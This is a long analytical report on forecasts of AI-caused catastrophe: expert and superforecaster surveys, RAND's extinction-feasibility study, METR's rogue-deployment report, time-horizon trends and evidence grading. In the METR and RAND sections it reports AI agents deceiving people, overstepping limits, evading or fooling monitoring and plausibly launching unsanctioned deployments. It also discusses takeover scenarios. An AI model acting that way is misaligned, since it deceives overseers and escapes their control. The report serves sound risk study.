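The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

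The tournament's AI experts had given 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, more than twice as much. The two groups consist of different experts, so the lower figures don't show that experts became less worried as AI improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the 277 who answered an earlier round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Most of them don't work on catastrophic risk. In 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That outcome is broader than extinction, but who was asked probably matters at least as much.

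In wave 9 the institute also asked for estimates of the risk in two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
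|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts who agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be could therefore still differ fivefold in their overall estimates for 2050 if they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards before one that large could happen.

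The panel's superforecasters gave tiny probabilities of extinction, but they did not dismiss AI risk in general. When asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

The word "catastrophic" can cover very different kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for the period 2025 to 2030. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a total surveillance state.

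| Event | MIT FutureTech's level | The institute's category |
|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths | Substantial | Major harm event |
| $100 billion of damage, no deaths | Catastrophic | Major harm event |
| Two million deaths | Catastrophic | Major harm event |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | Catastrophic | Global catastrophe |

A 5% chance of catastrophe on MIT FutureTech's scale could therefore describe a much milder world than 5% on the institute's. An advantage of dividing up points is that experts can't judge the worst case in isolation, because giving more points to the worst level means taking them from a milder one. The study also used two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take cost-effective precautions. Comparing the two shows how much experts expect such precautions to help.

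MIT FutureTech reports the average number of points for each level, which doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The average for "catastrophic" would be one point if one expert in a hundred put all 100 points there and the rest put none, meaning that one person was certain of disaster and everyone else had ruled it out. It would also be one point if all hundred experts put a single point there, meaning that they all agreed on a small risk.

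### How wording shifts the answers

The most quoted surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, since respondents to the latest one answered before most of the recent progress in AI, but their wording is still instructive. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

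AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 survey used four different questions about outcomes like extinction, and that each respondent who finished the survey saw two of them. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the result is robust. But one version asked only about the next 100 years while others had no time limit, so careful respondents should have given that version a lower number. The medians would also be similar if many people simply picked 5% as a respectable way of saying "unlikely but serious", so we can't tell from the agreement alone which explanation is right.

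The institute found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two versions also included different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Either way, most of these respondents can't have had a stable probability in mind before they read the question.

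Experts may be less suggestible, but they could still be pulled toward numbers they are shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The background material for the tournament's AI questions included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final medians of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe don't prove that anchoring happened. But because participants had seen the earlier estimates, the tournament is weaker independent support for those estimates than it would otherwise have been.

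The results of a sound question can also be reported misleadingly. In 2025 the institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded the result to match the question.

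Surveys that don't ask for probabilities can give a very different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that invited thousands of researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not the main answer. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about harm that seems nearly certain.

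In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is strong evidence of the respondents' views on policy, but nobody can convert it into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might want to slow down because the stakes are so high, and one who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown as unworkable.

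### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of it.

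| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

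On each of the four measures, the experts had given the outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. All four results depended largely on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is far too much.

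On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 320,000 tonnes and the experts' 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

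Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

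This result is humbling, but the choice of questions partly explains it. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The same rules would be useless for judging an unprecedented catastrophe. The no-change rule, for example, would predict every year that no such catastrophe will occur, so it would miss one that did.

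The biological forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine because participants gave no reasons for them and did not debate them. The institute's funders were concerned that open discussion of deadly pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so the institute understandably asked the questions about pathogen catastrophes in a separate survey instead of the main tournament. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance for a natural one.

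### Why short-term accuracy proves little about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so the accuracy scores give little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

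The usual scoring method makes this problem worse. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.955 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.835, a difference of 0.12. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, the superforecasters' 0.01% will score better than the experts' 0.35% by only about 0.00001, so the Olympiad question would count nearly 10,000 times as much. A forecaster's excellent overall score can therefore give almost no information about how well that person judges very rare disasters.

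Some sceptics argued in 2022 that advanced AI might not arrive in time to matter this century. AI has since progressed faster than they forecast, which weakens that argument but is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill people. A reader might reasonably treat the superforecasters' 2022 figures as out of date and probably too low, without assuming that the experts' figures were right.

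### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute tried another way to reward careful long-range forecasts, called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' answers received the best scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores on topics where outcomes come too late to be useful.

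The method assumes that people who understand a debate well can predict what others will conclude. It also penalizes carelessness. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at it are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about the distant future.

In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI. Among experts in the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people with better judgment were less worried about AI.

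One reason for caution is that the top fifth of the AI experts consisted of five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may simply know what their friends think.

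Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. Suppose almost everyone in a town wrongly believes a dam is safe. The resident who best predicts the neighbours' answers will get the highest score, and an engineer who has found a crack will gain nothing from it unless the neighbours find out too. High scores are some evidence that forecasters took the question seriously and understood other people's views, but they don't show that a 0.24% estimate is more accurate than a 3% one.

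Forecasts of intermediate-sized disasters test skill more directly. Wave 9 participants were also asked when they would expect an AI disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, if one happens at all. Assuming one does, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Combined with their estimates for 2050, this implies an overall chance of such a disaster by 2031 of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These probabilities are high enough that a few similar questions could reveal real differences in skill.

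Forecasting questions need precise rules. The panel had given a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

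The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. If he has, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI develops, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

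## Which uncertainties matter most?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have the means and a reason to kill people. Four separate uncertainties underlie that dispute: whether the harm is technically feasible, whether the constraints that block it will last, whether an AI system or a person would be motivated to cause it, and when the necessary capabilities will arrive. A constraint can be a physical limit, a safeguard, an institution, or AI systems' continued dependence on human labour. Someone who is fairly sure about three of the four uncertainties can still have little idea how large the total risk is if they can only place the probability of the fourth between 1% and 50%.

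### Whether the harm is technically feasible

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether an AI system could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. It counts only the death of every human being as extinction. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist on the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected people to be too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to kill them all.

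One sound scenario would be enough to refute the hypothesis, and other specialists could check it step by step, which they can't do with a bare probability. But failing to find one would be only weak evidence that none exists, because the team might have overlooked a method, and a system far more intelligent than its members might find methods that no person has thought of.

| Scenario | RAND's finding | Main obstacle to extinction |
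|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few weapons to kill a scattered population |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team couldn't tell whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

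The nuclear finding is the firmest of the three because it barely depends on what AI can do. The team considered three ways AI might start a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. According to Scientific American, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Better AI would not change those limits, though a large arms build-up could. Launching all of today's warheads could still easily kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

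The obstacle to extinction by pathogen is the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that an AI system would have to target isolated groups after the pandemic. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the verdict that "we cannot rule out the possibility". This is an admission of ignorance and doesn't imply either a small probability or a large one.

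Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The RAND team found that enough of certain gases, which are far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They call this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but admit that they don't know how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about. They therefore haven't shown that AI would make extinction by this route much more likely.

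Judging each method separately may also make extinction look harder to cause than it is. The Sociable reports that the team accepts that a capable adversary might use several together. A second attack would then only have to reach the survivors of the first, and a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Specialists disagree widely about feasibility, even for a single method. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction if one occurred. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.2% and the domain experts' imply 3.9%, about twenty times as high. The two groups' estimates of the annual chance of such a pandemic differed by a factor of only about seven, so more of their disagreement about extinction came from how deadly a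 pandemic could be than from whether one would occur. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant once the dangerous period begins. The 0.2% and 3.9% also aren't pure measures of feasibility, because they reflect views about how well people would respond.

Evidence about feasibility comes from physics, geology and the history of epidemics, and nobody can run a decisive experiment. More detailed studies could narrow the range of estimates, but a conclusive study might also help an attacker. The tournament's organisers kept pathogens out of open debate for this reason. Secrecy protects the public, but outsiders often have to accept the best evidence without being able to check it.

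### Whether present constraints will last

RAND's team also asked what an AI system would need in order to carry out any of the three scenarios. It listed four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice in time
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

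Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI system lacking any one of these would fail. The list can therefore supply indicators, meaning observable events that would change the assessment. For example, if a company ran a power station and its repairs entirely with robots, the fourth item would look less like an obstacle. Vermeer notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception in it. This is early evidence on the third item but has little bearing on the fourth.

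AI's dependence on human labour is probably the strongest constraint today. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians. In the pathogen scenario, the team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died, which would stop the AI before it could reach the survivors. Capable robots would weaken this constraint. A RAND paper on combining advanced robotics with AI found no straightforward way to regulate the risky combinations without hindering innovation, and urged governments to act before companies deploy the technology.

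Campaigners who work on existential risk objected that RAND had tested the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a nation of nine million surrendered. In their view, an AI system would first take control, which requires far less killing, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The constraints that protect people would therefore only have to fail at some point for extinction to become possible.

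This is a serious problem for RAND's list. An AI in control wouldn't need to avoid detection, because it would control the inspectors who might find its chemical plant. Its dependence on human labour would only delay it, because it could keep human technicians at work until it had robots to replace them.

The missing deadline makes a large difference to the probability. Suppose people have lost control, and the last constraint on extinction has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails is about 10% within ten years, 63% within a hundred and over 99% within five hundred. But it is almost certain to fail eventually only if the annual chance doesn't fall too quickly. If the annual chance halved every year, the total would level off at about 2%. This favours the objection, because people who have lost control mostly can't lower the annual chance by repairing weak safeguards,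 as people still in charge can.

Anyone making this objection still has to show that the AI's control would last. The Netherlands was free again five years after its surrender, though it had powerful allies and humanity as a whole would have none. They also have to show that an AI in control would want people dead, or would be indifferent enough to let them die out. RAND's findings are therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it would be for AI to exterminate people who can still fight back, but they don't put a limit on the risk of extinction after a loss of control. They also don't cover permanent disempowerment, which was the outcome in Carlsmith's six premises.

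Constraints can also weaken without anyone attacking them. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, who modelled how AI might erode human agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Delegating decisions could feel convenient until AI had shaped all the options people choose from. Boudreaux worries that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" at which people lose their agency. An analyst waiting for a visible failure could therefore miss the loss of agency.

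Evidence about constraints goes out of date. An engineer can test whether a safeguard stops today's models, and an economist can check how many people a data centre employs. But whether those constraints hold in 2040 depends on AI systems that don't exist yet and on decisions that companies and governments haven't made. A long record of safeguards holding is also less reassuring if they have only been used against weaker systems.

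### Whether anyone would be motivated

RAND's team thought extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios unless some actor deliberately sought it. That condition is demanding because very few people or groups have ever wanted everyone to die. If the team is right, the main protection against extinction is the lack of a motive to cause it.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI system to want extinction, because a system could seek power without any hostility to people. Extinction could then be a side effect, just as people have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms. RAND doubted this in the geoengineering case because producing the gases on such a scale would mean hiding the work from human observers, which nobody could do by accident. That reasoning assumes the observers could still intervene. So whether an AI system would have to want extinction, or only something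 that people stand in the way of, depends on whether humanity has already lost control.

The risk from human attackers depends as much on how many people have the means as on how rare the motive is. Suppose each group capable of causing a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of wanting to. If their motives are independent, the chance that at least one wants to is about 0.1% with ten such groups and 9.5% with a thousand. Cheaper and more capable AI could therefore increase the risk from malicious people by giving more groups the means, even if the motive stayed just as rare.

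More evidence is hard to get about both AI systems and people. Someone planning mass murder has strong reasons to hide it, and there have been too few attackers to estimate a reliable rate. An AI system can be studied far more closely than a person, but it may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and researchers disagree about how much experiments in artificial settings reveal. The systems that matter most also haven't been built yet, so their aims may differ from those of current models.

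### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoided some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question about existing systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. METR defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

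The report sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions.

| Heading | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Means | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries. |
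| Motive | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The quality of the monitoring varied, and a skilled person could disable or fool it, but current models would find this very hard. |

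METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if a company was determined to shut it down.

The two parts of this conclusion differ in strength. "Plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, so the first part would be true whether the chance was 2% or 60%. The second part is firmer, and it is based on what the agents were able to do. Even if the evidence about their motives turned out to be badly wrong, the limit on what they could achieve would still hold. Assessors can therefore reach a fairly confident conclusion about present risk without settling what AI systems want.

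The limit applied only to the models and safeguards of 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. A rogue deployment also falls far short of a catastrophe, and a small one might do no harm.

METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw without the public ever knowing and could remove their own confidential information. It noted such removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these disclosures make its report more credible. But the missing information probably isn't random, since companies have more reason to withhold bad news than good. The evidence on motive also depends heavily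 on incidents that the companies chose to disclose.

### When the capabilities arrive

Researchers have far more data on the pace of AI progress than on motives or constraints. The best-known measure of that pace is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though it may finish in minutes.

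*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

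These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as the title of their report continues. A test can separate two models only if it contains tasks that one can do and the other can't, and the best models can now do most of the older tasks. Timing a longer task takes days of an expert's work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that there are few very long tasks and that testers often guess how long a person would need. One model released early in 2026 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

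The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

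Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks AI can complete don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the earlier growth in time horizons, but it can't explain the past year's growth, which came at much longer tasks.

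A larger doubt is whether success on these tests carries over to ordinary work. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their lag on such tasks is probably not permanent.

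*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. One extrapolation gave the best models of 1 September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI, which implies a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes.

The comparison is useful, but the gap may be smaller than it appears. The 26.7 hours came from converting a general index of AI ability into task lengths, so it isn't a METR measurement. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible for anyone, a model would have to succeed on about 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would sharply reduce its measured horizon.

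Even a very large gap in task length can amount to a modest delay if progress stays exponential. The next table gives illustrative estimates of how long it would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% reliability) | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 12 minutes (work at OpenAI, 80% reliability) | 4.0 years | 7.8 years |

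A starting point 135 times lower means a delay of about two years at the faster growth rate and four at the slower one. Naam would object that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly than extrapolated, which could make the delay much longer. The growth rate therefore matters more to that dispute than the starting point.

The growth rate could also rise. OpenAI has published data on how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. These data come from one company and one kind of text, and nobody knows how a given drop in error translates into the ability to do a job. According to Newsroom America,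 METR suggested in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI speeds up its own development, forecasts based on past doubling times will underestimate future growth.

These measurements don't show how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that the threshold is the ability to complete a 2,000-hour software task, or any software task. RAND's list of required capabilities includes deception and control of physical systems, and METR found early in 2026 that agents were weak at stealth and strategy. An analyst can therefore be right about the trend in coding and still be wrong by years about when a system could cause a catastrophe.

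### How much each uncertainty contributes

A sensitivity analysis measures how much each input to a calculation affects the result. The example below uses illustrative ranges, not published estimates. Each factor is the probability that a condition holds, given that the conditions above it hold. Multiplying all four gives the risk of a particular catastrophe within a chosen period.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the uncertainty |
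|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is feasible | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 42% |
| Constraints fail | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 12% |
| Someone is motivated | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 42% |
| Capabilities arrive in the period | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3% |
| **Product** | **0.000003** | **0.18** | **60,000** | |

The risk could be anywhere from three in a million to 18%, so the highest result is 60,000 times the lowest. Learning the exact figure for feasibility would cut that ratio to 1,200, while learning the exact figure for arrival would only cut it to 20,000.

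The shares in the last column are calculated on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. The width of each range on this scale is ln(high ÷ low), or 3.91 for feasibility, 2.08 for constraints, 3.91 for motivation and 1.10 for arrival. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms (a measure of spread) add up. If all four ranges also have the same shape on this scale, each variance is proportional to the square of the width. The squares are 15.3, 4.3, 15.3 and 1.2, which add up to 36.1, so feasibility and motivation each account for 42% of the total.

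The extreme results are unlikely, because all four factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The average risk is about 0.3% if all values in each range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and about 1.8% if they are equally likely on an ordinary scale. Two analysts could therefore agree on all eight numbers in the table and still get average risks that differ sixfold, because they assumed different distributions within the ranges.

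The shares also depend on how wide the analyst makes each range. Someone who became convinced that AI systems naturally seek power might narrow the range for motivation to between 0.1 and 0.5. Feasibility would then account for 65% of the uncertainty and motivation for only 11%, so motivation is not always one of the two biggest unknowns, as it was in the original table.

Correlation can change the ranking much more. Conditional probabilities, which Carlsmith used, account for one event making another more likely, but an analyst's errors about the four factors can also be related. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably set the estimate for arrival too low, and may also underestimate how easily AI could overcome technical obstacles and replace human workers. The forecasters in the 2026 panel argued that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is another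 reason to expect a link.

Suppose that, on the logarithmic scale, arrival has a correlation of 0.7 with both feasibility and constraints, that those two are related only through arrival, and that motivation is independent. Knowing the right figure for arrival would then remove about 53% of the uncertainty in the total, up from 3%, because it would also reduce the uncertainty about feasibility and constraints. The figures for the other factors are 61% for feasibility, 43% for constraints and 29% for motivation. The percentages add up to more than 100% because learning about one factor can also reduce uncertainty about others. Arrival moves from last place to second, even though its own range has not changed.

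Some correlations are negative. For example, early proof that AI could help cause a particular disaster might prompt governments to tighten safeguards. If feasibility and constraint failure had a correlation of −0.5 and the other factors were independent, knowing the probability that constraints fail would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because a higher chance of constraint failure would usually come with a lower chance that the harm is feasible, and the two would nearly cancel out.

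The time window also changes the ranking. For a two-year window, an analyst might put the probability that the capabilities arrive anywhere from 0.001 to 0.3. For a century, the range might be only 0.8 to 0.99. An analyst who accepts the objection to RAND's report might also raise the range for constraint failure over a century to between 0.5 and 0.95, since constraints would have so long to fail. The next table again assumes that the factors are independent.

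| Share of the uncertainty | Original ranges | Two-year window | Century, accepting the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 42% | 23% | 49% |
| Constraints | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Motivation | 42% | 23% | 49% |
| Arrival | 3% | 48% | under 1% |

Better data on AI progress would therefore help most with estimating the near-term risk, because a delay of a few years could push the danger beyond the period being assessed. Over a century, the same delay would hardly matter, and almost all the uncertainty would come from feasibility and motivation, for which evidence is much scarcer. An analyst who rejected the objection could reasonably give constraint failure a range of 0.1 to 0.95 over the century, which would raise constraints' share of the uncertainty from 1% to about 14%.

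## How is the strength of the evidence graded?

Feasibility and motivation had the widest ranges in most of those examples because the evidence about them is thin, but a probability on its own can't show this. Some analysts therefore also give an evidence grade, which rates how good the evidence for a claim is, separately from how likely the claim is. (The United Nations' climate panel does something similar.)

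Analysts commonly make the mistake of lowering a danger's probability because they find only poor studies of it, which treats a lack of knowledge as evidence of safety. Grading the evidence separately from the probability helps prevent this. Readers can also check a grade by reading the studies, and dispute it if they disagree.

### Grading studies of loss of control

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but nobody had systematically rated the evidence for that risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, rating each study on three kinds of validity.

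Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, a model might seem to recognise that it is in a test when it has only memorised a public set of questions. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property. A study of self-copying might test whether a model can copy its own files, but not whether it can pay for a server to run them on. External validity is whether the results would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in realistic conditions.

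Three members of the team separately rated each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" for each kind of validity, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" rating makes a study "speculative". Otherwise, a study with at least two "reasonable" ratings counts as "highly plausible" evidence if it found the property and "highly implausible" if it found against it. The remaining studies count as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

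The team then combined the studies of each property. One strong study is enough for a "highly" grade only if every study with the opposite finding is speculative. If weak studies are split roughly evenly, the property is graded "speculative".

| Property | Studies for / against | Grade | With stricter marking | With more generous marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and pursuing goals alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
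| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that still works in training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
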